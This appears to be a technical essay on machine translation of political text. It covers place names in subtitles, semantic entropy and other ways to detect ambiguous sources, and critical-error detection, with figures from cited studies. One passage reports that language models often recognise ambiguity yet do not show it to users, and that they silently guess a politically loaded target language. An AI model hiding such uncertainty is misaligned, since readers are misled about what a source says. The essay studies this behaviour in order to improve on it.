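A term list can fail when the software translates a quotation. Suppose a Chinese official says "Diaoyu" in Chinese, NHK's English report turns it into "Senkaku", and the software then produces Chinese subtitles. In this back-translation, restoring "Diaoyu" would match what the official said, while following the list would make the official appear to have used Japan's name. A reasonable rule is to keep the name the broadcaster uses in narration and the name the speaker uses in quotes, which requires the system to identify who is speaking. The two subtitles that the press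 reported read like narration, so "Senkaku" would have been right for NHK there.

The subtitle service already displayed two general notices, saying that the translation was automatic and that it might not be complete. A Chinese viewer could not learn from either one that the English had "Senkaku". A short, specific flag could add this, such as "Senkaku in the English original". If the subtitle keeps the Japanese name, the useful note is "known in China as Diaoyu". Neither note needs to mention who owns the islands, and a live subtitle would not have room to explain the dispute fairly.

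## Whether models notice that a source is ambiguous

Software can find a quotation mark or a hearsay verb by its form, but many ambiguous sentences have no such marker. The Chinese sentence *Gōngjī de shì jǐngchá* consists of "attack", a linking phrase and "police". Without context, it can mean that the police attacked someone or that someone attacked the police. A natural English translation can express only one of these meanings. If it expresses the wrong one and the system doesn't flag the ambiguity, the reader will blame the victims for the violence. Quality estimation would probably not catch the error, because each English version correctly translates one of the two readings.

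### Semantic entropy

The usual way to look for such ambiguity is to measure semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled translations over different meanings.

The program first draws translations at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose it draws ten for the police sentence and gets versions such as "The police attacked", "It was the police who attacked" and "The police were attacked".

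It then groups the translations by meaning. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares them in pairs and puts two in the same group if each follows from the other. "The police attacked" and "It was the police who attacked" go in the same group. "The police were attacked" goes in a different one, although it differs from the first by only one word.

Finally, the program calculates the entropy of the groups:

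H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the share of samples in the first group, and so on. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls this version "discrete", because it counts samples instead of adding up the model's own probabilities for them. If seven of the ten translations have the police attacking and three have them under attack, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A 5–5 split gives 0.69, the most that two groups can produce. If all ten translations agree, the entropy is 0.

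Grouping mistakes can change the entropy a great deal. If the second model wrongly separates "The police attacked" from "The police launched an attack", the group of seven might split into four and three, raising the entropy to 1.09 even though the translations contain no new meaning. If the model treats "attacked" and "were attacked" as equivalent, the entropy falls to 0 and the ambiguity goes undetected. Ten samples are also too few to catch many of the less likely readings.

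### Gender in four languages

A model that notices ambiguity should have higher entropy on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with WinoMT, a collection of English sentences about people in various jobs, grouped in sets that differ only in a pronoun. "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" shows that the mechanic is a woman, but replacing "she" with "they" leaves the gender open. Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian usually need a masculine or feminine noun for both versions.

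The researchers drew 128 translations of each sentence into each language. Their main measure was a close relative of semantic entropy that scores how similar the translations are to one another instead of sorting them into groups. They then calculated a *relative entropy*:

(entropy of clear sentences − entropy of ambiguous sentences) / average of the two

The result should be negative. For OPUS-MT, a family of dedicated translation models, the Spanish figure was (1.23 − 1.12) / 1.175, or about 0.09, so the model's translations varied more when the English was clear. OPUS-MT's results for all four languages show that better translation did not bring better-placed uncertainty:

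| Target language | Translation quality (COMET, an automatic score) | Correct gender in clear sentences | Entropy, clear | Entropy, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.9 | 68% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 83.6 | 64% | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Russian | 79.4 | 49% | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Ukrainian | 70.8 | 45% | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Translations into Spanish and French were the best overall and had the most accurate genders, but entropy was higher on clear sentences than on ambiguous ones. Translations into Russian and Ukrainian had the expected higher entropy on ambiguous sentences, even though they got the gender wrong in about half of the clear ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that translates clear sentences well will also have higher entropy on ambiguous ones.

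Even the expected pattern may have little to do with gender. When the mechanic sentence had "they", OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns for "mechanic" in all four languages. The entropy was 0.00 in French but 2.38 in Ukrainian, so the Ukrainian translations varied a lot even though none used a feminine noun. A flag triggered by the Ukrainian score would have been correct, but the samples could not have supplied the missing feminine translation.

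Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a version of OPUS-MT with a correction meant to weaken the link between jobs and genders. In Ukrainian, the correction replaced one fixed choice with another, making the mechanic feminine every time the English had "they".

The study used OPUS-MT and M2M100, dedicated translation systems that are now several years old, and gender is a narrow kind of ambiguity. It still matters in political text, for instance when a report mentions an unnamed protester or source. Ambiguity about who attacked whom would be easier to see in a set of sampled translations because it changes the whole event, but only if the model produces both versions.

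### Chinese sentences with two readings

For *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear Chinese sentences and phrases. It covers 18 grammatical patterns that can be read two ways, including the pattern of the police sentence. They also used CHAmbi, an older collection drawn mostly from the internet.

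Eleven versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, translated each sentence into English 50 times. Standard methods for comparing sentence meaning missed small but important differences, such as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". Mo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 label 200,000 pairs of translations as equivalent or not, and trained a smaller model on those labels to group the translations by meaning.

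All eleven models had higher average entropy on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones, in both collections. This is the best evidence so far that language models' translations reflect ambiguity in the source, but the differences are small. Among the versions trained as assistants, Qwen3-32B had the widest gap on the new collection, averaging 0.50 on ambiguous sentences and 0.36 on clear ones. With averages this close, any threshold for flagging ambiguous sentences would probably miss many of them or flag many clear ones.

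The gap was wider in *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. Companies turn these into assistants through *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Instruction tuning made the Qwen models' translations better on average but much more uniform. For example, the phrase *bǎohù zhǔrén de māo* can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced the first reading in 40% of its samples and the second in 42%, with the rest unusable or in other groups. After instruction tuning, it produced the first reading every time.

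Two assistants can also consistently choose different readings. The assistant version of Qwen3-8B always translated the source as a cat that protects its owner, while Qwen3-14B always translated it as an instruction to protect the owner's cat. Each had an entropy of 0, but comparing one translation from each would have revealed the ambiguity.

Comparing models is not a complete solution, however. When Mo and colleagues pooled the samples from all eleven models, the average entropy was 28% higher for ambiguous sentences (1.29) than for clear ones (1.01). For Qwen3-32B alone, the difference was 39%. Models also disagree about sentences with only one reading, sometimes because one of the models is wrong.

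### When a model always picks the same reading

As the cat example shows, the main weakness of semantic entropy is that a model with a fixed preference looks certain. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a language model that gives the same wrong answer five times and so gets an entropy of 0. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that most current methods share this weakness because they measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other, not whether they are correct.

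Fixed preferences often follow what is common in the training data. One of the Chinese sentences has the same structure as the police sentence, but with "protect" and "the weak". It could mean that the weak protect someone, but in at least 92% of every tested model's samples, someone protected the weak. Choosing the more common meaning is usually sensible, but it is riskier in political news, because events often make the news by being unusual. If a model's training data mostly describes police attacking protesters, the model may produce that version every time, even when protesters attacked the police.

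Tests on English questions suggest that semantic entropy misses a lot of ambiguity. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. They drew ten answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and checked how well the semantic entropy of those answers predicted the labels.

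Their measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy reached only 0.54. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar averages, between 0.53 and 0.58 for three groups of models, on four sets of questions about texts and images.

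These figures may not carry over directly to translation. A question can be ambiguous because it omits a date or place, and a translator would omit it too. But the tests confirm that agreement between samples is weak evidence that the input has only one reading.

High entropy is also hard to interpret. Ten translations may disagree because the sentence has two readings or because the model can't reliably translate one of its words. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) showed that common uncertainty measures work well on questions with a single answer but become almost useless on ambiguous ones. A translation system should therefore not tell readers that the original has two meanings just because the samples disagree, since one of those meanings may be a translation error.

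A model may contain information about ambiguity that doesn't affect its outputs. In the same study of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA. It reached only 0.56 on TriviaQA, a quiz collection whose ambiguity labels came from another language model. The method also requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial systems usually don't have.

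Another approach is to change the input slightly and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, expanded "Who's" to "Who is", or added openings such as "Hey so". They pooled the answers to all versions of a question and measured the disagreement among them. The better of their two methods had an average AUROC of about 0.63 or 0.64 for each group of models. Having a language model rephrase the questions worked less well. In one comparison, it reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.64, apparently because the model chose one reading when it rewrote the question.

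Small changes to the input don't always move a model off its preferred answer. On one set of image questions, Chen and colleagues' detector missed 164 ambiguous examples. For 69 of them, the model gave at most two different answers across all the altered versions.

The Chinese results suggest that replacing a noun would be a stronger test for translation. When the sentence contained "help" and "that old man", the assistant version of Qwen3-8B made the old man the helper in every sample. When "the weak" replaced "that old man", it made the weak the recipients of help in 78% of samples. Neither result alone suggests much doubt, but together they show that the model can interpret the structure either way. A translation system could substitute "students" or "soldiers" in the police sentence and check whether the attackers become the victims.

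Replacing a noun can also make an unambiguous sentence ambiguous. Mo and colleagues give the English example "saw the child with a telescope", in which either the child or the observer may have the telescope. In "saw the child with a bag", only the child plausibly has the bag. Replacing "bag" with "telescope" would wrongly suggest that the original was ambiguous, so a change of roles is a reason to examine the sentence more closely but does not by itself justify a flag.

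### Listing the possible readings

A more direct method is to ask a model what the source could mean before translating it. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on questions, images and database requests. Their program prompts a language model for several clarified versions of the input, each with a different interpretation, and merges any that mean the same thing. In one variant, the model estimates how likely each interpretation is. The program then calculates the entropy of the interpretations.

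For the police sentence, the list should contain "the police attacked someone" and "someone attacked the police". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, even if the model would translate the sentence the same way every time. The method therefore depends less on which translation the model produces.

Nahum and colleagues compared this method with others that generate the same clarifications but then answer each one and measure how much the answers differ. A model with little information about a subject may give the same guess for two interpretations, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer differently when only the wording has changed, which makes the source seem more ambiguous than it is.

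Leaving out the answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63, mostly through gains on images and database requests. On ordinary questions, the best versions of the two approaches were almost equal. The saving in computation was much clearer. On these questions, the variant with estimated probabilities produced 157 tokens per question, compared with 645 for one of the methods that used answers.

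The experiment did not include translation, where the approach would have another advantage. The system can put a listed interpretation straight into a flag, such as "This could also mean that someone attacked the police," whereas a reader can't learn the missing meaning from a semantic entropy of 0.61. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes a similar format for chatbots, in which the model gives several answers and states the interpretation behind each.

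The system would also have to compare the list with its translation, because it doesn't need to flag an ambiguity when the English keeps both readings. Mo and colleagues found that entropy was often no higher for Chinese sentences with unclear pronouns. One likely reason is that the translator can write "he" in English without deciding who it refers to.

Asking a model to list the possible readings of a passage doesn't remove its bias towards common ones. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) found that language models asked for every interpretation of a database request usually listed only some of them, mostly the most straightforward. So an unusual reading that a model never produces in translation may also be missing from its list.

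A model may also miss a reading because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film cannot give the other answer, although the question is just as ambiguous. In their tests, larger models had learned more of the possible answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full number. Many political phrases pose the same problem, such as a slogan that sounds harmless nationally but is a threat in one region. If a translation model has never encountered the regional meaning, neither sampling nor listing will reveal it.

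Models can also invent readings. Mo and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning and found that the model sometimes called a sentence ambiguous because a term was broad or the subject was missing, although neither created a second reading of the kind they were looking for.

Tang and colleagues' program can filter out some of these inventions. For each possible answer, it has the model write a clearer question that should lead to that answer, then asks the model the new question several times. It keeps the answer only if the model gives it reliably. A translation system could do something similar by rewriting the Chinese to say clearly that someone attacked the police, translating it again, and checking that the translation has this meaning. That would show that the model can express the second reading consistently, but the system would still need to check separately whether the original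 sentence allows that reading.

### Recognising ambiguity without reporting it

The simplest test is to ask a model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues asked twelve versions of Gemma and Qwen for a one-word answer. A model that called every sentence in the new collection clear would have been right 57.7% of the time. Only two models did better, and the best reached 62.7%. Several gave almost the same answer for every sentence. Asking them to reason step by step made their answers more balanced but often lowered overall accuracy.

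The reasoning sometimes contained the information needed to flag an ambiguity. For example, one Chinese phrase can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". Qwen3-32B's reasoning listed both meanings, described the second as less natural, and then classified the phrase as unambiguous. A translation system that did this would not show the reader the alternative it had found.

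Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the gap between recognizing ambiguity and signaling it. They tested ten language models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. They asked each model whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked the question itself and recorded whether the model answered, refused or asked for clarification.

GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked about ambiguity. When given the same questions without that prompt, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. Most of the other models asked less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear ones, so its requests were not a useful sign of ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

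"Knowing" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement, because GPT-4.1 also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous. It did much the same with questions that people had rewritten to remove an ambiguity. The instruction to act as experts in ambiguity may have led the models to find it in clear questions.

This would be a serious problem for a translation system that flagged every sentence it judged ambiguous. Suppose 5% of the sentences in a political article are ambiguous and the system has GPT-4.1's success rates. Of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag about 492, or roughly 13 false alarms for each correct flag.

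When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification even less often, on 0.3% of ambiguous questions instead of 2.3%. The passages generally did not settle what the person asking had meant, but they gave the model material for an answer. A long article around an ambiguous sentence might have the same effect in translation, by making one reading seem more natural without ruling out the other.

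*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-turn conversations, found that most models became less likely to ask for needed clarification as the conversation continued. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers. If so, developers might train models to ask about ambiguity or flag it instead.

People don't set a very strong example of asking about ambiguity. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build, and found that the builders' questions were rarely about ambiguous wording. The builders could often continue and correct a misunderstanding later, but someone reading a translated speech usually can't.

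Su and Cardie's study used models that are now old, and it did not test translation. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested translation with eight newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3. The researchers asked each model to translate an English recipe, for either a national dish or pancakes, into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the requests in English and 16 other languages.

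The models usually guessed instead of asking for clarification. All eight tended to translate into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often. They also switched between fewer pairs of request and output languages, with 25 for GPT-5 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 35 to 42 for each of the four Chinese models.

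The experiment produced 15,680 responses from 1,568 different combinations of model and request. The researchers repeated every request ten times at a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so the repeats added little variety to the evidence. GPT-4o classified the responses and may have made some mistakes.

Some models explained their guesses, most often Kimi K3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5, which usually referred to a war, an occupation or colonial rule. Users can at least see from such an explanation that the model had to choose. Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the fewest explanations, so its users would often have received a recipe in Russian or Arabic with no reason given.

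This shows that current models will make a political assumption to complete a translation, but the ambiguity was in the user's instruction, not in the recipe, which had only one reading. A model that responds with "Which language do you mean?" might still give only one reading of *Gōngjī de shì jǐngchá*, because the request to translate it into English is clear.

The right response is also different. Asking the person who wrote "enemy" is useful because they can say which language they meant. But a reader who can't understand a Chinese report can't tell the system who attacked whom. The system should show both readings unless the user wrote the sentence or can contact its author.

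## Whether systems can catch serious mistranslations

Even when a sentence has only one reading, a system can get it wrong. General quality scores are poor at catching such errors because they reflect the whole sentence, and a serious error may change only one word. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of Meta models covering 1,600 languages, cites a Swedish sentence about a cucumber that was translated as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger." The paper's guidelines give such a translation 2 out of 5, but automatic metrics penalized it less because almost everything else in the sentence was right. They could also underrate the error in a translated news report that names the wrong country as an attacker but is otherwise correct.

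*Critical error detection* is a narrower task than quality estimation. A program takes a source sentence and its translation and labels the translation as either containing a critical error or not.

### What counts as critical

Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, count an error as critical if the meaning changes so drastically that it could mislead readers and affect their health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. They began with five categories from a 2021 contest:

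- **Toxicity:** the translation adds, removes or changes abuse, profanity or incitement to violence.
- **Safety:** it changes something that affects the reader's health or safety.
- **Names:** it loses, changes or invents a person, place or organisation.
- **Sentiment or negation:** it adds or drops a "not", or turns a positive sentence into a negative one.
- **Numbers:** it changes a figure, date, time or unit.

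They added a category for wrong instructions and another for any other critical change of meaning. Political mistranslations fit this scheme unevenly:

| Mistranslation | Category |
|---|---|
| "Good morning" becomes "attack them" | Toxicity |
| "We will not close the border" loses its "not" | Negation |
| A death toll of 30 becomes 300 | Numbers |
| Protesters who attacked the police become the victims | Only "other" |
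| "The minister allegedly embezzled funds" loses "allegedly" | "Other" at best |
| Macron's *emmerder* becomes "to bug" | Toxicity, if a milder word counts |
| Senkaku becomes Diaoyu | None, since both names denote the same islands |

Dropping "allegedly" changes no name or number, adds no abuse, and leaves the sentence as negative as before. A detector that uses the five original categories could therefore pass the translation and still be correct under those categories.

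Mistranslated insults can be hard to classify as critical or not. Al Sharou and Specia saw systems make strong words milder and mild words stronger. In one abusive comment, Google Translate turned "piss off" into the Arabic for "rape". Most annotators would call that error critical, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much a translation can soften *emmerder* before it misleads readers.

Even trained people apply these categories differently. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators per language label errors in Chinese, Italian and Arabic translations of the same 100 English comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement on whether a translation contained any critical error was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. Agreement on the type of error was lower, at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42. Half of the comments had features such as abuse or misspellings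 that the researchers expected to cause translation problems, which probably made the errors easier to agree on than those in a typical news report. Some disagreements arose because an annotator read a fluent translation without checking it against the English.

### Three English–German tests

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested eleven models on three sets of English sentences with German translations. WMT-21, from the 2021 contest, contains mistakes a translation model made in translating Wikipedia comments, and three translators labelled each pair. WMT-22 is from the 2022 contest. In SynCED, a newer set, a language model planted the errors.

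The main score was the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations the detector flags and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of good translations it passes and FP the number it wrongly flags. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only 951 of the 17,280 test pairs in WMT-22 contain an error, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 94.5% of the time.

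| Test set | Pairs with an error | Best MCC from prompting alone | Best MCC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 30% | 0.42 (GPT-4o) | 0.51 (GPT-4o mini) |
| WMT-22 | 5.5% | 0.62 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.92 (GPT-4o mini) |
| SynCED | 50% | 0.97 (GPT-4o) | 0.95 (GPT-OSS-20B) |

Fine-tuning here means further training on about 170,000 labelled pairs from the same three collections. The two GPT-4o results come from a majority vote of three answers, which raised the model's score by only 0.01 on each set.

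The WMT-21 result is the most relevant to a live service because a translation system made those errors by itself. The separate scores for good and bad translations imply that the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini found about 65% of the errors and that about 65% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about 15% of the good translations.

The 0.92 on WMT-22 is harder to interpret. Chopra and colleagues attribute the higher scores on this set to clearer cues, but do not explain how the errors in the set arose. A much smaller model, mmBERT, reached 0.88 on WMT-22 but only 0.38 on WMT-21. The errors in WMT-22 may therefore follow patterns that a model can learn from the set's 155,511 training examples but that may not appear elsewhere.

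The researchers also discouraged flagging in some prompts, telling the GPT models to report an error only with clear evidence and to pass the translation if uncertain. This is the wrong default for a quoted accusation, where even a 1% risk can justify a flag. GPT-OSS-120B found about half of the WMT-21 errors with a short prompt, but only about one in ten with a longer prompt that included a similar instruction. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

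A detector that gives a probability would be more useful than one that answers yes or no, because a developer could adjust its threshold to the stakes. The European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* describe a step towards such a detector, in which several language models judge whether a translation is free of major and critical errors, and logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, combines their judgements.

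Small models can sometimes detect serious mistranslations. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. The best scores were 0.39 on WMT-21, 0.42 on WMT-22 and 0.88 on SynCED. GPT-4o scored 0.42 on WMT-21, only slightly higher, so a journalist with leaked documents could get similar help without sending them to a company. The smallest models tended to miss errors in names and numbers.

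All of these models are now old, and no one appears to have published a test of a leading 2026 model on WMT-21. Newer models probably score higher, but the *Last Translation Benchmark* suggests they may still miss errors made by newer translation systems.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (*SynCED-EnDe 2025*, 2025) built SynCED from short English sentences from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and British government guidance. DeepL, a commercial service, translated them into German. GPT-4o then rewrote half of the translations, adding one error to each. The 500 errors in the test set are divided equally among names, numbers, negation, toxicity and health.

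Chopra and colleagues partly attribute the high scores on SynCED to its equal numbers of good and bad translations. Balanced examples may help a model during training, but the balance of the test set explains little. A detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good translations gets an MCC of 0.85 whether errors appear in half of the pairs, as in SynCED, or 30%, as in WMT-21. GPT-4o also scored 0.95 on SynCED with a short prompt and no extra training.

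A more likely explanation is that planted errors have little to do with how difficult the source is. Suppose DeepL correctly translates "Do not take this with alcohol" and GPT-4o then deletes the "not". The detector has to compare two simple sentences that contradict each other. Real errors tend to occur where the source is difficult, and the detector may misinterpret it in the same way as the translator. Al Sharou and Specia give the example of a misspelt warning, "Admin's beware of him". Systran's translation software turned it into the Italian for "Admin is aware of him". A detector can't catch this error without first working out what the writer meant.

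Quality checks can make planted errors even easier to detect. Language models rechecked every SynCED pair three times, and people then verified the test set. This removes failed attempts to plant an error, but it may also remove errors too subtle for the models to notice. Real errors are not filtered this way. The labels in WMT-21 are also less reliable because its annotators often disagreed, so even an excellent detector could not match all of them.

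GPT-4o scored 0.97 at detecting errors it had planted. Llama 3.3 70B, from another company, scored 0.96 on the same errors, so they were easy to spot even for a model that hadn't planted them.

Planted errors are still useful for testing types of mistake that ordinary collections lack. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) has 5,332 of them in 24 languages, all in manuals for farm machinery. Some turn a requirement into a recommendation, and others remove a condition so that an instruction always applies. Claude Opus 5.5 checked a sample of 192 planted errors and marked 7 as invalid. The test also includes 18,317 unmodified passages to measure how often a detector flags ordinary translations.

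A test on political text could change "must withdraw" to "should withdraw", or delete "reportedly", to measure whether detectors can find such changes at all. A high score would not show that they also catch a translator's own errors, such as misreading a hearsay verb, but a low score would be a clear warning against relying on them.

### When errors are rare

Whether a flag is likely to be correct depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector. If b is the share of sentences with a critical error, r the share of those errors that the detector catches, and f the share of good sentences it wrongly flags, then

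share of flags that are right = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 sentences. The first detector is hypothetical, and the second roughly matches the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's results on WMT-21.

| Detector | Sentences with an error | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 550 (5.5%) | 495 | 473 | 51% |
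| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Catches 65%, wrongly flags 15% | 550 (5.5%) | 358 | 1,418 | 20% |
| Catches 65%, wrongly flags 15% | 50 (0.5%) | 33 | 1,493 | 2% |

The 5.5% error rate comes from WMT-22. The 0.5% rate is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often current systems make critical errors in political text. As translation systems improve and errors become rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's flags will be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at an error rate of 0.5%, the first detector would have to reduce its false alarms from 5% of good sentences to about 0.45%.

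A flag that is right 8% of the time can still be worth showing. An 8% risk is below the 20% threshold for the earlier weather report, but sixteen times the 0.5% threshold for the accusation. If the first detector does not flag a sentence, the remaining risk of a serious mistranslation is only about 1 in 1,900.

The number of false alarms is a good reason to combine a detector with an estimate of the stakes. If 300 of the 10,000 sentences are accusations and the error rate among them is also 0.5%, flagging only those would produce about 15 false alarms and one or two correct flags. Readers could tolerate that more easily than 543 flags, although most of the flags would still be wrong. The warning should therefore say "Check this sentence against the original" rather than "This sentence is mistranslated", which would usually be false when only 8% of flags are correct.

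### Which words are wrong

A flag on a long sentence is more useful if it shows where the problem is. *Word-level quality estimation* is meant to mark the words in a translation that are wrong.

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 methods across 12 translation directions. Some use only the translation model. The simplest of these is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a word, which is high when the word was unlikely. Another runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the surprisal varies. The study also tested XCOMET, an estimator trained on errors marked by people.

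In translations from English into Italian, a human editor had also changed 51% to 60% of the words XCOMET marked. But XCOMET marked only 26% to 32% of all the words the editor had changed. The lack of marks is therefore weak evidence that a translation is sound, but readers may treat it as a guarantee.

XCOMET normally gives each word a fixed label. Sarti and colleagues got better results by adding up the probabilities it assigns to minor, major and critical errors, which gives each word a continuous score. A developer can then lower the threshold for flagging a word to find more errors, though this also produces more false alarms.

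The comparison assumes that the human marks are correct, but people often mark different words. In one collection, six professional editors corrected the same translations into Italian and Dutch. Sarti and colleagues compared each editor's changes with those of the other five, using a score where 1 means perfect overlap. The editors averaged 0.41 and the best XCOMET version scored 0.37, so it disagreed with the editors only slightly more than they disagreed with one another.

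Editors change words for reasons of style as well as meaning, and would probably agree more often about a dropped negation. When they disagree, the number who changed a word is informative. Most of the methods matched this count better than they matched a single editor's marks. A system could use a faint highlight for a word that one editor in six might change, and a strong highlight for a word that most would change.

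*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found some agreement between the errors that language models and experts marked in ordinary translations. The translated texts were test questions for language models, not political text.

Marking words in the translation works especially poorly for omissions. If "We will not close the border" becomes "We will close the border", every word in the translation corresponds to one in the source, so there is no wrong word to underline. The system needs to attach a note to the whole sentence or mark the omitted word in the source.

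### When an unlikely word is correct

Surprisal also raises false alarms on words that are one of several good choices, because probability spreads over synonyms just as it spreads over whole wordings. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the German *Ich werde anfangen*, which can be "I will begin" or "I will start". If both translations appear equally often in the training data, the model learns to give "begin" and "start" a probability of about 0.5 each. It can't give both a high probability, because its final step, *softmax*, makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

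Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer to the model, the *Sigmoid Head*, which scores each token separately:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a number the layer computes for that token. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so "begin" and "start" can both get 0.9. The original model still writes the translation, and the new layer only rates it.

Training this layer requires examples of wrong words. At each step, the program treats the word in the training translation as right and draws ten others to treat as wrong. It never draws words that the original model already considers unusually probable, since those are probably synonyms. For example, if the training sentence has "begin", the program doesn't teach the layer that "start" is a mistake.

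Sigmoid Head scores track translation quality much better than ordinary softmax probabilities do. For Tower, a language model specialised in translation, Dinh and Niehues compared both with human ratings of other systems' output. Over four language pairs, the average correlation was 0.06 for softmax and 0.22 for the Sigmoid Head. COMET Kiwi, an estimator trained on human ratings, reached 0.38. On biomedical texts in seven language pairs, the Sigmoid Head averaged 0.33 and COMET Kiwi only 0.20, probably because COMET Kiwi was trained on a different kind of text. Political speeches might also differ from its training material, but the study did not include any.

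The method could hide some of the passages that most need a flag, because two likely words are not always synonyms. In the earlier example of the protester, if both *el* and *la* were likely, the program would not treat either as wrong, and the Sigmoid Head might rate both highly. The reader would then not learn that the translation required a choice between them. The same may happen with "embezzled" and "allegedly embezzled" if the training data often drops the hedge. A system that uses such scores to find errors would still need to compare the meanings of the likely alternatives.

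### Added toxicity

Developers can build more specialised checks for some categories of mistranslation. One such category is *added toxicity*, where a translation is more abusive, profane or inciting than its source, as when "good morning" became "attack them". Alastruey and colleagues measure it with OmniTOX, a classifier that gives any sentence a toxicity score.

The classifier tends to score some languages higher than others, even when the text is harmless. The researchers correct for this by subtracting each language's average score on a collection of harmless sentences:

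added toxicity = (translation's score − target language's average) − (source's score − source language's average)

Suppose the Arabic greeting scores −4 and harmless Arabic averages −3.5, while the Hebrew "attack them" scores 1 and harmless Hebrew averages −3. The Hebrew is 4 points above its average and the Arabic is 0.5 below its own, so the added toxicity is 4.5. The program flags a translation if this figure is above a threshold and the classifier estimates more than a 20% probability that the translation is toxic. For most language pairs, the researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless sentence pairs exceed it. The 20% requirement removes many of these false alarms.

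Alastruey and colleagues tested four translation models in 207 languages. A toxicity-detection program flagged between 0.25% and 1.10% of translations into English, and between 0.04% and 0.07% of translations out of English. They conclude that none of the models adds a meaningful amount of toxicity.

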